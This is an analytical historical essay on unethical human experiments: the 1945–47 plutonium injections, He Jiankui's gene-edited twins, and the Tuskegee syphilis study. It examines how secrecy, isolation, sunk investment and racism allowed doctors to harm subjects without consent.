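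Moss and Eckhardt explain in *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, a 1995 history in the Los Alamos laboratory's own magazine, that the laboratory could not measure the plutonium inside a living worker directly and had to estimate it from his urine. The method was to divide the amount of plutonium in a day's urine by the fraction of the body's plutonium that a person excretes each day. Animal experiments suggested that this fraction was 0.01 per cent, so a worker carrying one microgram would pass about a tenth of a billionth of a gram a day. But the rate differed by up to five times among rodents, and nobody knew the human figure. If it was double the assumed rate, the laboratory would estimate twice the true dose and retire people it needed, and if it was half, the laboratory would underestimate the dose and leave workers in danger.

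Plutonium was a real danger to the laboratory's workers. On 1 August 1944, plutonium solution sprayed from a tube into the mouth of a young chemist, Don Mastick. By June 1945 Louis Hempelmann, who ran the laboratory's health group, was warning that exposure in one group of workers seemed to be "getting completely out of hand". Two weeks after Mastick's accident, Hempelmann had asked Oppenheimer for a research programme. Oppenheimer agreed to work on detecting plutonium, but wanted any experiments on animals or people done elsewhere if possible. By the end of August 1944, Hempelmann and Oppenheimer, with Stafford Warren and a Los Alamos chemist, had a plan that included "tracer experiments on humans".

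In March 1945 Hempelmann's group asked the project's army doctors to find a hospital patient. Moss and Eckhardt write that there was no time for more animal experiments, because Los Alamos was working seven days a week towards the July bomb test. This explains the three injections in April and May, but not the other 15, which doctors gave after Japan had stopped fighting.

### Ebb Cade

Ebb Cade, a cement worker in his fifties, was in the army hospital at Oak Ridge with a broken forearm, thigh and knee after a car accident. Apart from a chronic urethral infection, he was in good health. On 10 April 1945 a doctor injected him with 4.7 micrograms of plutonium. The Nuclear Museum reports that Joseph Howland, an army doctor, told government investigators in 1974 that he had given the injection. Howland said that Cade had not consented, and that he himself had objected and gone ahead only when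 his superior, Hymer Friedell, gave him a written order. Friedell denied this.

Surgeons still had to set Cade's bones. When they operated on his knee, about four days after the injection, they took pieces of bone so that Los Alamos could measure how much plutonium had reached the bone. Doctors later pulled 15 of his teeth, which the laboratory also analysed. There may have been a medical reason for pulling them, since his gums were diseased and many of his teeth had decayed. The hospital collected his urine almost continuously for six weeks, then on and off until the 89th day.

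In May, Wright Langham, the Los Alamos biochemist who analysed the samples, told a conference in Chicago that Cade was an elderly man whose age and health left "little or no possibility" that the injection could affect the normal course of his life. ACHRE describes Cade as an apparently healthy man in his early fifties and says the injection put him at some risk of cancer, though probably a small one. Cancers from radium took roughly 10 to 30 years to appear, and a man of that age could well live another ten, so calling him elderly made the risk look smaller than it was.

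Cade's results were not much use on their own. His excretion levelled off at about 0.02 per cent a day, twice the animal rate, but his kidneys may not have been working normally. Langham proposed repeating the study on somebody with healthy kidneys. He also wanted Cade's urine for as long as Cade was available. Five years later, Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1950) was still discussing how to get samples from him, in a letter filed under a secret cover sheet. Cade died of heart failure in April 1953. In July 1974 an investigator for the Atomic Energy Commission answered a request to locate him.

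### The other patients

| Hospital | Patients | Dates of injections | What the evidence suggests patients knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1 | April 1945 | Nothing; the doctor who said he gave the injection recalled no consent |
| Chicago | 3 | April–December 1945 | That a radioactive substance might help other people and was "not necessarily" for their own benefit |
| San Francisco (University of California) | 3 | May 1945–July 1947 | Nothing in some cases; in others, a misleading description of a new substance |
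| Rochester, New York | 11 | October 1945–July 1946 | Nothing |

The evidence about consent is weak. The Chicago wording comes from an investigator's memory in 1974, and part of what we know about San Francisco comes from a second-hand account. One committee member disagreed with the committee's interpretation of this evidence. But even the Chicago wording misled patients, because "not necessarily" implied that the injection might help them.

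The doctors considered the risk of cancer and reasoned that plutonium could not cause it in somebody who would soon die of something else. At Chicago they therefore kept the largest doses, about 95 micrograms, for two patients who were already dying. At Rochester they gave about five micrograms to people with chronic illnesses who they believed would probably not live ten years. This was roughly five times the limit for plutonium in a worker's body, which the Manhattan Project had cut from five micrograms to one in June 1945. A smaller dose would have been hard to measure. In a draft report written after the injections, Langham and Samuel Bassett, the physician in charge at Rochester, acknowledged that parts of the body could receive ten times the accepted safe dose of radiation. They wrote that they had met this "dilemma" by choosing subjects with short life expectancies.

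Their predictions of how long patients would live were poor. According to Moss and Eckhardt's dates, five of the 11 Rochester patients lived more than ten years after the injection, and two of those five lived more than 37. In San Francisco, doctors injected Albert Stevens, a 58-year-old house painter, because they thought he had stomach cancer and about six months to live. Surgeons removed much of his stomach and found a benign ulcer. Stevens lived almost 21 years after the injection and died of heart disease at 79. He received the largest total dose of radiation of the 18 patients, more than 850 times what an average American receives from ordinary sources over the same period.

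ACHRE could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone. At least two survivors had slight bone changes of unclear significance. The committee did establish that the doctors had wronged the patients by deceiving them and using them as a mere means to an end. In a related study at Rochester, doctors did intend to cause physical harm. They injected six patients with uranium to find the dose that caused the smallest detectable harm, and reported that the sixth patient's dose had done this.

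Distance from the patients made the injections look like a laboratory problem to the scientists at Los Alamos, who prepared the plutonium and analysed the samples while doctors elsewhere chose the subjects. When a malnourished alcoholic patient at Rochester died six days after his injection, Langham advised Bassett to use ten times as much in the next terminal case. He wrote that the larger dose would make his own work "considerably easier", and he felt reasonably certain that it would do no harm. Bassett was willing to look into it but never found a suitable patient. According to the Nuclear Museum, many of the doctors who gave the injections did not know exactly what they were injecting.

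The experiments did answer the question about workers. Langham's group found that excretion falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly. By 1950 they could describe this with the formula Y = 0.20 × X^−0.74, where Y is the percentage of the original dose in one day's urine and X is the number of days since the dose. This gives 0.2 per cent on the first day and about 0.007 per cent on the hundredth. The body excretes less than a tenth of its plutonium in five years, so the group advised that a worker who reached the limit should never handle it again. ACHRE agreed that the results still protect nuclear workers, but saw no reason why the doctors couldn't have obtained them honestly, since members of the public had written to the government volunteering for radiation research.

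### Consent rules and secret files

In December 1946 the army refused to authorise further experiments of this kind at the University of California. On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over from the Manhattan Project. Friedell had just recommended publishing the Chicago results, arguing that they revealed nothing the secrecy rules protected. In February a commission official overruled him in a memorandum that ACHRE quotes. The official had found no statement that the patients had consented, and he feared "a devastating lawsuit" and the publicity it would bring. In March the head of the commission's medical division gave legal problems as the main reason for withholding the paper, and neither man claimed that publishing it would help a foreign power.

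That April the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set conditions for future research. An experiment had to offer some prospect of helping the patient, and at least two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood the explanation and was willing. In November he asked for the patient's own "informed consent in writing". Seventeen of the 18 plutonium injections had taken place by April, and they met neither of that month's conditions. The commission would release reports of earlier secret experiments only if the experiments had met such conditions, which gave it a reason to keep the plutonium files closed.

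The eighteenth injection is evidence on whether the lack of rules had been the problem, because it came three months after Wilson's first letter. On 18 July 1947, doctors in San Francisco injected plutonium into the leg of Elmer Allen, aged 36, and then amputated the leg because they believed he had bone cancer. Two physicians recorded that they had explained the experiment and that he had agreed, as Wilson had asked. The dose was far too small to treat anything, and ACHRE thought it unlikely that anybody told Allen he could not benefit. Other researchers may never have seen Wilson's conditions. According to a summary by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), ACHRE found that officials often failed to publish consent guidelines or pass them to the experimenters who needed them.

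The concealment lasted for decades. Langham's full report, finished in 1950, circulated only narrowly until 1971, although the plutonium safety rules relied on its data. In 1955 Hempelmann advised the commission on how to examine former workers without telling them why. He suggested that researchers pose as life insurance agents. In a letter that ACHRE quotes, he remarked that finding an excuse was harder with workers than with former hospital patients. When the commission traced the survivors in 1973, it did not tell two of them the purpose of the tests. It told Allen's doctor and the families of dead patients that the tests concerned past medical treatment.

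Secrecy also affected the patients' care. Moss and Eckhardt attribute the lack of follow-up after 1947 partly to researchers moving to other jobs and partly to embarrassment within the new commission. As a result, nobody monitored the health of the only people who had received precisely measured doses of plutonium.

### He Jiankui's embryos

He Jiankui returned to China from the United States in 2012 to run a university laboratory in Shenzhen and a company, Direct Genomics, that made DNA-sequencing machines. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019), an investigation for the journal *Science*, reports that he then planned to disable the CCR5 gene in embryos conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). He would do this with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The CCR5 gene codes for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells.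 The prospective fathers had HIV, but standard sperm washing already kept the virus from the embryos. The editing was meant to protect the children from infection later in life, and they could pass the change on to their own descendants.

On 10 June 2017 two couples came to He Jiankui's university to discuss taking part in the trial. He Jiankui and a junior colleague took them through the consent forms in a meeting of about 50 minutes. He Jiankui warned of "some serious things that might be scary", meaning the ordinary IVF procedures. One form said that the technique might produce a baby "naturally immunized against AIDS". The couples had strong reasons to say yes, because they had fertility problems and, like the others in the trial, had suffered from the stigma of HIV. The two witnesses were Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate in Texas, and Yu Jun, a prominent Chinese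 geneticist, both scientific advisers to Direct Genomics. In Cohen's account of the meeting, nobody was responsible for representing the couples or the future children.

The twin girls Lulu and Nana were born in October 2018. The Economist's *The affair of the gene-edited babies rumbles on* notes that He Jiankui claimed to have disabled both copies of the gene only in Nana. Lulu kept a working copy, so even if the theory was right, she had no protection from HIV. Neither girl had the natural mutation that makes some people resistant, because the editing had produced new changes to the gene that nobody had studied in a person. He Jiankui had also warned that CRISPR could cut DNA in the wrong place. His team tested the embryos before implanting them, so he could have known that Lulu would bear the risks of editing without the benefit. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who defended parts of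 the work, told the Associated Press that using her embryo suggested the researchers cared more about testing the technique than about preventing disease.

Evidence of He Jiankui's ambition dates from before any embryo reached a womb. On 7 March 2017 he applied for ethical approval to HarMoniCare, a Shenzhen hospital, promising the greatest achievement in science and medicine since IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize. That August he asked a business consultant to look for investors in "genetic medical tourism", and in 2018 he discussed opening a clinic with a New York fertility doctor. Ryan Ferrell, whom he hired to handle publicity, thought money mattered to He Jiankui mainly as a way to change things. It is less clear whether he was racing other scientists. Other Chinese teams had edited embryos that could not develop, but Cohen names no rival who was about to start a pregnancy.

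The application carried seven signatures. After the news broke, HarMoniCare said that its ethics committee had never met about the project and that the signatures were probably forged. Investigators in Guangdong province announced in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged documents and evaded supervision, and The Scientist reported the forgery finding. The investigators published no evidence, and He Jiankui had not publicly admitted anything by the time of Cohen's article. Even genuine signatures would have offered little protection, because the committee's chairman had been a director of Direct Genomics.

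### The people who knew

Ferrell counted about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing before it became public. They included a Nobel laureate, an IVF specialist, business executives and, by He Jiankui's own account, a deputy head of a Shenzhen district. Church told Cohen, "He had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'." Most of those who spoke to Cohen said they had disapproved, but none of them warned the public, and none is known to have alerted a regulator.

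Some people thought their disapproval had been enough to stop He Jiankui. In January 2018, Matthew Porteus, a children's cancer specialist at Stanford, spent more than half an hour angrily telling him why the study was wrong, and assumed that this had dissuaded him. By then He Jiankui had tried and failed to start one pregnancy. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, hoped that a friendly relationship would slow him down. Stephen Quake, who had supervised him at Stanford, advised against the experiment and later told him to get proper ethical approval, advice that relied on a review committee to act as a check. When Quake heard of the pregnancy in April 2018, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

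Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised Direct Genomics, told He Jiankui that he was risking the child's health for no real medical need, and asked not to be kept informed. Another adviser to the company secretly hoped the pregnancy would fail. Yu said he had been chatting with Deem during the consent meeting, had not known of any plan to implant edited embryos, and paid little attention to things that were not his business. Ferrell had misgivings but took the job because the pregnancy had already begun.

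Deem's role remains in dispute. His lawyers said that he had not met the parents of the edited children. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, cites a 2022 report by the news site STAT that Deem regularly received data on the subjects during the trial, including DNA sequences from the children. Deem denied this too.

In *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, published in *Nature*, Kofler (2019) reviewed the reasons these scientists gave. They had been unsure what He Jiankui intended, or believed he had given up. They felt bound to keep a colleague's confidence, and they knew of no international body to tell. Kofler argued that a worried scientist could still have approached a dean or a scientific society. In *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) gave more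 weight to the lack of an international reporting channel and proposed creating one.

The lack of a channel for reporting the work excuses some scientists more than others. Porteus believed there was no longer anything to report, but Quake and Mello knew that a woman was pregnant. It was too late for a report to prevent that pregnancy, but it might have prevented the second one, which He Jiankui announced in November. It might also have brought independent doctors to the twins. Confidentiality is a weak reason to protect an experimenter when the people at risk are children who could not have agreed to the experiment.

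### Exposure, prison and the new companies

The trial became public by accident, when a reporter found a description of it that He Jiankui had posted on an official Chinese registry without telling Ferrell. *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui's CRISPR babies*, an extract from the Stanford law professor's book on the affair, dates the first story to about 8.15 a.m. on 26 November 2018 in Hong Kong, where a summit on genome editing was about to open. The Associated Press had reported the births by 10.48. More than 100 Chinese scientists soon signed a statement calling the work crazy. He Jiankui defended the work at the summit on 28 November, and his university dismissed him in January.

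The institutions around him then disclosed little. Stanford cleared Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus without releasing details of its review. His own university promised an independent international inquiry, but it had not taken place by the time of Cohen's article. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), Chinese censors removed news stories that asked what had happened to the twins. A year after the announcement, Marchione of the Associated Press reported that nothing was known about their health. The Atomic Energy Commission had similarly withheld the records of an experiment it had not designed.

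On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. The court also confirmed that a third edited child had been born. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and went back to research on embryo editing, now targeting Alzheimer's disease. In 2025 he was promoting this work on social media and said he was not planning pregnancies.

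China has made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would do so. Private interest has nevertheless revived. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced about $30 million for research on heritable editing, and a New York start-up called Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, entered the field. Both said they would study safety before attempting a pregnancy. The same year, three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. By the end of 2025 nobody had publicly reported a fourth edited child.

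### Did isolation cause the harm or hide it?

Some of the secrecy was plainly concealment. The 1947 memoranda record a fear of lawsuits, but they were written after most of the injections, so that fear cannot have led anyone to give the injections. There is also good evidence that doctors did not need a secret project to experiment on patients without asking. ACHRE found that this practice was common in American hospitals in the 1940s. A 1946 letter described the San Francisco injections as no different from the hospital's normal experimental method, and most of the investigators on Beecher's list worked openly. Between 1953 and 1957, long after the public learned about atomic bombs, doctors in Boston injected uranium into 11 dying patients. One was an unconscious man whom nobody ever identified, so the doctors had no relative to ask.

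A polonium study at Rochester suggests that secrecy nevertheless made a difference. Starting in November 1944, doctors there gave polonium, a radioactive metal also used in the bomb, to five patients with cancer. They outlined the problem to patients on the wards and took volunteers. Polonium was not yet a classified subject, whereas even secret documents referred to plutonium by a code name. If the Rochester doctors had stopped caring about consent, they would have had no reason to ask for it. But five patients are very few, and ACHRE could not reconcile this account with what it knew of the other injections. Secrecy also did not force the doctors who injected plutonium to deceive anyone. They could have withheld the name of the metal and still said that the injection was an experiment that would not help the patient.

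The reaction in 1947 is further evidence that isolation mattered. Officials who had not planned the injections saw within weeks that consent was a problem, and within four months the commission had written rules. Their motives were partly selfish, but they noticed a problem that people inside the project had treated as routine. An outsider with the same fear of lawsuits might have demanded consent in 1945. So isolation kept away the people most likely to stop the plutonium doctors, and it then allowed officials to deceive the survivors for another 26 years. It probably did not make the doctors willing to use patients, since many of them shared that willingness with the rest of their profession.

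The objection is stronger against He Jiankui, who had made the case against his experiment himself before he began. At a meeting in California in early 2017, he said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied for approval to do it. Quake had discouraged him early on, and others later did too. If he forged an approval after hearing these objections, he was hiding a decision he had already made.

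Yet his choice of confidants may have misled him about how serious the objections were. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, met him on the morning the story broke and thought the criticism surprised him. That evening he told the summit's organisers that he had met all the criteria in the leading American and British reports on heritable editing. He may have been pretending, but he had heard objections one at a time, in private, from people who mostly stayed on good terms with him, and one of them had congratulated him on the pregnancy.

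Isolation had a clearer effect on the people He Jiankui told. Few of them could have known how many others shared their doubts, just as Robert Wilson at Los Alamos did not know that Rotblat had left over the same question. Months of private advice had not stopped him. Public condemnation ended his trial within days, but by then the twins had been born and the second woman was pregnant.

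## The Tuskegee syphilis study, 1932–1972

The Tuskegee syphilis study ran for forty years while its doctors published the results in medical journals, whereas publicity ended He Jiankui's trial within days. The US Public Health Service, the federal agency responsible for controlling disease, followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, and about 200 men without it for comparison. Its doctors let the infected men believe they were receiving treatment, and several times stopped them from getting it elsewhere. The study continued despite open publication, which suggests that researchers can harm people even when outsiders are able to object.

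### A survey planned for six months

In 1929 the Julius Rosenwald Fund, a Chicago charity, began paying the service to test and treat Black people for syphilis in six southern counties. Macon County, which includes Tuskegee, had the highest rate, about 35 per cent. The project showed that mass treatment was possible there, but the Depression ruined the charity's finances and it withdrew. Taliaferro Clark, head of the service's venereal disease division, had written the project's report. With most of the county's known cases still untreated and no money to treat them, he decided in 1932 to study them instead. Brandt (1978), in *Racism and Research*, quotes him calling the county a "ready-made situation".

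Syphilis begins with sores and rashes, then becomes latent, causing no symptoms, sometimes for decades. In some patients it later attacks the heart or the nervous system. In 1932 doctors treated it with injections of arsenic compounds and bismuth. The treatment was toxic and could take up to two years, but it helped. Figures published that year showed satisfactory outcomes in 85 per cent of treated patients with latent syphilis and 35 per cent of untreated ones. Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General, nevertheless hoped the study might show that latent cases did not need treatment. A government inquiry, the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel, found no written protocol (*Report on Charge I*, 1973). Clark's letters describe a study of about six months.

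He sent Raymond Vonderlehr, a doctor in his division, to find infected men between 25 and 60. Only about 20 per cent of the people Vonderlehr tested had syphilis, and more of them than expected had already received some treatment. The men came only because he offered to treat them. He told them they had "bad blood", a local term for syphilis that could also mean other illnesses. Most received mercury ointment, which did not work, and some younger men received too little of an arsenic drug. The last examination was a spinal tap, a painful puncture of the lower back that shows whether syphilis has reached the nervous system. The men's invitation letter described it as their "last chance for special free treatment".

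### From examinations to autopsies

In the summer of 1933 Vonderlehr proposed following the men for another five to ten years. Oliver Wenger, who ran the service's venereal disease clinic in Arkansas, replied that "we have no further interest in these patients until they die", meaning that only an autopsy could prove what syphilis had done to a man's organs. Reverby (2022), in *An Opportunity of This Kind*, traces this emphasis to criticism from heart specialists, who had told the service that examinations and X-rays were not enough to prove damage from syphilis. The criticism was fair, and the doctors responded by planning to wait for their patients to die. Vonderlehr soon succeeded Clark as head of the division, so he could approve his own proposal.

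Alabama required a family's signature for an autopsy, though no law required the men's consent to the study. After the first widow asked for $150, Vonderlehr saw that burial money would persuade others. From 1935 the Milbank Memorial Fund, a New York foundation, paid about $50 for each death, and later $100 or more. Eunice Rivers, a Black nurse who stayed with the study throughout, gave the men tonics and aspirin, arranged their transport and asked their families to sign. By 1971, according to government records, 428 of the men had died and doctors had performed 234 autopsies.

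### Keeping the men from treatment

In 1934 Vonderlehr asked local Black doctors not to treat the men, and the service sent lists of their names to physicians in the county. In the early 1940s the service warned Alabama's health department not to treat them when a mobile clinic came to Tuskegee. In 1941 the army called up some of the men, found that they had syphilis and told them to start treatment at once. The service gave the draft board a list of 256 men to exempt from treatment, and the board agreed.

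Poverty explains why so many of the men were untreated in 1932. But when the army drafted some of them and ordered their treatment, the Public Health Service got the order lifted. Defenders of the study have argued that the service only observed the effects of poverty, because the men would never have received treatment anyway, but that argument fails for the men who were drafted.

The evidence about penicillin is more mixed. By the late 1940s some specialists recommended it for late latent syphilis, and it was generally available by about 1953. The service never offered it to the men, and Vonderlehr wrote to a colleague that he hoped antibiotics had not "interfered too much with this project". Yet by 1952 almost 30 per cent of the infected men had received some penicillin, and 7.5 per cent had received an adequate dose. In *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, the physician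 Robert White (2020) cites such men to dispute the usual claim that the study denied them penicillin. The Ad Hoc Advisory Panel heard conflicting testimony about whether doctors had turned men away.

Some doctors also doubted in the early 1950s that penicillin helped patients who had been infected for so long. In *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*, panel member Jay Katz, a doctor at Yale Law School, considered this dispute irrelevant. He argued that the investigators should have told the men about the available treatments and let them choose.

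### How many men died

The study's own papers recorded the harm. In 1936 the doctors reported that only 16 per cent of the infected men showed no sign of illness, against 61 per cent of the comparison group. Ten years later they reported that the proportion of men who had died was nearly twice as high in the infected group as in the comparison group. In 1955 they attributed about 30 per cent of the deaths among autopsied infected men to syphilis of the heart or nervous system.

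Brandt concludes from the 1955 paper that at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of the disease. The higher figure is based on the assumption that syphilis would kill the same share of all the infected men as of those autopsied, which would give about 120 deaths, but the men whose families allowed an autopsy may not have been typical. The summary of a 1969 government meeting put the number at seven. Katz estimated that lack of treatment had markedly shortened at least 40 lives. Popular accounts often give larger and more exact totals, such as the 128 deaths and 40 infected wives reported by the news site Mic. Somebody may have reached 128 by adding the two ends of the range, 28 and 100.

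Nobody knows how many wives and children caught syphilis because a man went untreated. A New York Times article reproduced by the University of North Carolina reports that the government has paid for the medical care of infected family members since 1975. Even a reliable count of deaths from syphilis would not show how many the study caused, because some of the men would have gone without treatment anyway.

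### Who objected, and who decided to continue

Irwin Schatz, a 33-year-old doctor in Detroit, came across a report on the study's first thirty years in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*. He wrote to one of the report's authors on 11 June 1965, according to the National Library of Medicine's catalogue entry for the letter, *M38-10*. Schatz suggested that the service and its doctors "re-evaluate their moral judgments". The letter went to another of the authors, Anne Yobs of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that had taken over the study in 1957. She told her superiors that it was the first letter of its kind and that she did not plan to answer it. Schatz never got a reply, and Civil Beat (2013) reports that the letter came to light only in 1972, after a records request by the Wall Street Journal.

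According to the minutes of a 1965 CDC meeting, those present briefly mentioned the "racial issue" and decided that it would not affect the study. They did not reconsider whether to treat the men, but planned to tell anyone who asked that the men were past the point where therapy could help and were getting better medical care than they otherwise would.

The next objection came from Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients with venereal disease for the Public Health Service in San Francisco and heard about the study from co-workers. He filed an official protest on 6 November 1966. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the protest compared the study to the Nazi experiments condemned at Nuremberg. In Newswise's *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study 50 Years Later. Why It Still Matters*, Martin Tobin, a professor of medicine, says the CDC replied that the study was too important to science to stop.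 Buxtun kept complaining, and the CDC eventually called a meeting to review the study.

Five advisers met at the CDC for three hours and ten minutes on 6 February 1969. They were professors of medicine, community medicine and ophthalmology, Alabama's state health officer, and Clyde Kiser of the Milbank Memorial Fund. The last two came from institutions that had supported the study for decades. Sidney Olansky, who had helped to write several of the study's papers, attended to supply information. Nobody represented the men, and the committee included no lawyer.

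One adviser repeatedly insisted that the doctors had a moral obligation to treat the men. The others decided against treating men who had no signs of active disease. Treatment can set off a violent reaction as the bacteria die, and they feared that this might kill men whose hearts or nerves syphilis had already damaged. But they could have explained the danger to the men and let them decide. The group also thought that the study could still yield medical facts and that nobody would ever repeat it. Katz, who had read a longer transcript, reports that the committee worried about criticism and took comfort in the idea that good relations with the local medical society would spare them from having to answer it. In his report to his foundation, Kiser discussed the study's scientific limits but, according to Reverby, did not mention its ethics.

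The CDC's own staff soon had doubts. In 1970 Yobs, who had declined to answer Schatz, was one of two doctors who recommended procedures for an orderly end to the study. That September James Lucas, the assistant chief of the venereal disease branch, wrote that nothing learned from the study would "prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis", but he still advised continuing it as before.

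Buxtun finally told a journalist friend, and the Associated Press published the story on 25 July 1972. In August the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed the nine-member advisory panel. On the panel's advice, the assistant secretary for health ended the study in November. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, treatment was not authorised until March 1973, so the survivors waited about eight months even after the public outcry. The panel wrote that no one should face an avoidable risk of death or injury without freely and intelligently consenting to it. It judged the study unjustified even in 1932, and held that the men should have been offered penicillin by 1953. Brandt criticises the panel for overlooking letters in the National Archives that proved the service had lied to the men. The government settled a lawsuit on behalf of the men and their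 families in 1974, and President Clinton apologised in 1997.

### What publication did not do

The doctors reported the study openly to their profession. They read their first paper to the annual meeting of the American Medical Association in 1936 and published 13 articles in all, one of them in the Milbank foundation's own journal. Mead Jasperse and Kelly conclude from this that a rogue group of scientists was not solely to blame. In 1966, after Beecher's article appeared, Milbank's expert board discussed unethical research, but Reverby found that the board did not discuss the Tuskegee study, which Milbank had been funding for 31 years.

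A closed circle of colleagues can also isolate researchers, and this fits the people in charge of the study. Thomas Parran, whose 1932 report on Macon County had suggested such a study, became Surgeon General and sat for decades on the Milbank board that reviewed the study's funding. Leroy Burney worked on the study as a young officer, later became Surgeon General, and was president of Milbank when the press exposed the study. Such people had little reason to see it as an outsider would.

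The doctors who read the papers and stayed silent were too broad a group to be called isolated in any useful sense. The simpler explanation for their silence is that most of them saw nothing wrong, or did not think it their business. Some may have been afraid to speak. A letter nominating Schatz for an award in 2009, quoted in an obituary that the news site Portside reposted, said that criticising such senior figures could have harmed his career.

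The men did not know they were in an experiment, and they were unlikely to find out from a medical journal. When newspapers reported the study in 1972, people outside medicine reacted at once. This supports the idea that outsiders notice what a profession has come to accept. However, these readers had lived through the civil rights movement, and the same story might not have ended the study in 1936.

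### Past investment as a reason to continue

The officials were protecting years of observation, not a large sum of money. The service put the study's costs at about $1,800 a year in 1935, and Milbank spent $20,150 altogether. In 1933 the officials already had a group of men whom they had examined and left without proper treatment, and finding another group would have meant testing a county again. Once they had decided to wait for autopsies, much of the value of the earlier examinations depended on following the men until they died. Treating the men at any point would have spoiled the record, and the officials would have lost more as the record grew longer.

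This reasoning is sound up to a point, because a study that follows people for twenty years can answer questions that a two-year study can't. Parran told Milbank in 1939 that the study's value was "incalculable" for this reason. The mistake was to treat the harm to the men's health as already done, when each further year without treatment put them at new risk.

Wenger made the argument in its most extreme form at a seminar in 1950. He acknowledged that "we have contributed to their ailments and shortened their lives", but concluded that the doctors had "a high moral obligation" to the dead men to make the study as good as it could be, not that they should treat the survivors. The harm had become a reason to continue, because stopping would mean that the dead men had suffered for nothing. At the 1969 meeting, J. Lawton Smith, the ophthalmologist, told the group that they would never have another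 study like it and should "take advantage of it".

Smith's remark could still be a judgement about future results. Lucas's memo the next year is better evidence that past work had become a reason in itself to continue, since he recommended continuing even though he expected nothing of practical use. The data were also poor by then, because doctors had moved men who caught syphilis from the comparison group to the infected group, and nearly all the surviving infected men examined between 1968 and 1970 had received some treatment. Habit might also explain Lucas's advice, because stopping, unlike continuing, required someone to make a decision and admit what the agency had done.

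The Tuskegee doctors had measured the harm by 1936 and continued the study for another 36 years. Their case differs somewhat from what Vaughan found at NASA, where shuttle engineers accepted more risk because flights kept returning safely.

### Racism and the four pressures

Historians including Brandt, Reverby and James Jones, whose *Bad Blood* (1981) was the first full history of the study, treat racism as central to explaining it. Many American doctors then believed that Black people were promiscuous, especially prone to venereal disease and unwilling to accept treatment for it. Clark blamed the county's untreated syphilis partly on these supposed habits. To anyone who assumed the men would never seek treatment, observing them without treating them seemed to deprive them of nothing.

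The doctors' own experience contradicted this belief within months. Vonderlehr wrote that the men wanted treatment so much that the study would probably collapse without free drugs. Yet, as Brandt notes, the 1955 paper attributed the men's low use of penicillin to "stoicism" and a suspicion of hospitals, without mentioning that the men thought government doctors were already treating them.

The most direct evidence is the conduct of Joseph Earle Moore, a leading syphilis specialist at Johns Hopkins. Moore had written that doctors should treat latent cases. Between 1890 and 1910 a clinic in Oslo had withheld treatment from almost 2,000 patients, and Moore called this an experiment that nobody should ever repeat. Yet he then advised on the Tuskegee study, making an exception because he thought syphilis in Black people was "almost a different disease".

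John Heller, who had recruited the comparison group, told reporters in 1972 that the study had "no racial side". Its defenders point to the Black professionals who took part. Eugene Dibble, the medical director of the hospital at the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college, supported the study and helped with the autopsies. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* even says the founders were genuinely dedicated to improving Black people's lives. That is believable of Dibble, whose patients could not afford treatment and would have benefited if latent syphilis turned out not to need it, but it is hard to believe of officials who reported how sick the men were and five years later asked a draft board to leave men untreated. Brandt argues that Black participation shows how powerful the racial assumptions were, and *The 5Ws of Racial Equity in Research* adds that none of the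 Black professionals had the authority to change the study.

The study began after the money for treatment had run out, when Clark had a group of untreated patients he could write a paper about. Racism alone doesn't explain the timing. The same agency had treated Black patients in the same county under the Rosenwald project, and Clark had written the report saying that such treatment could work. His racial beliefs are unlikely to have changed between that report and the study. Officials then kept lists, wrote to draft boards and shipped organs on ice for decades because they wanted the results. Contempt doesn't explain this work, since officials who simply did not care about the men would have neglected them, as much of American medicine did.

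The other pressures explain less. Optimism about results helps explain the beginning, when Cumming hoped that treatment would prove unnecessary, but not the years after the 1936 paper ended that hope. Career incentives are clearest in the case of Dibble, who told the head of the Tuskegee Institute that the Institute would get credit for research that people would want "all the world over". There is little evidence that the white officials needed the study for promotion.

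The four pressures could perhaps have produced a short study like this one even if the doctors had regarded the subjects as equals. Caesar Boeck, who ran the Oslo clinic, withheld treatment from white Norwegians, and the researchers on Beecher's list withheld penicillin from American servicemen. But Boeck believed the mercury treatments of his day were worthless, and the clinic stopped withholding treatment by 1910, when an effective arsenic drug became widely available. The Tuskegee doctors began their study more than twenty years after that drug appeared.

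Poverty and powerlessness, as well as race, made people seem usable in both the Tuskegee study and another Public Health Service study in Guatemala. From 1946 to 1948, doctors led by John Cutler, who also worked on the Tuskegee study, deliberately infected Guatemalan soldiers, prisoners, prostitutes and psychiatric patients with venereal diseases. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* argues that neither study could have taken place among wealthier Americans. In Alabama, segregation added to the subjects' poverty and powerlessness.

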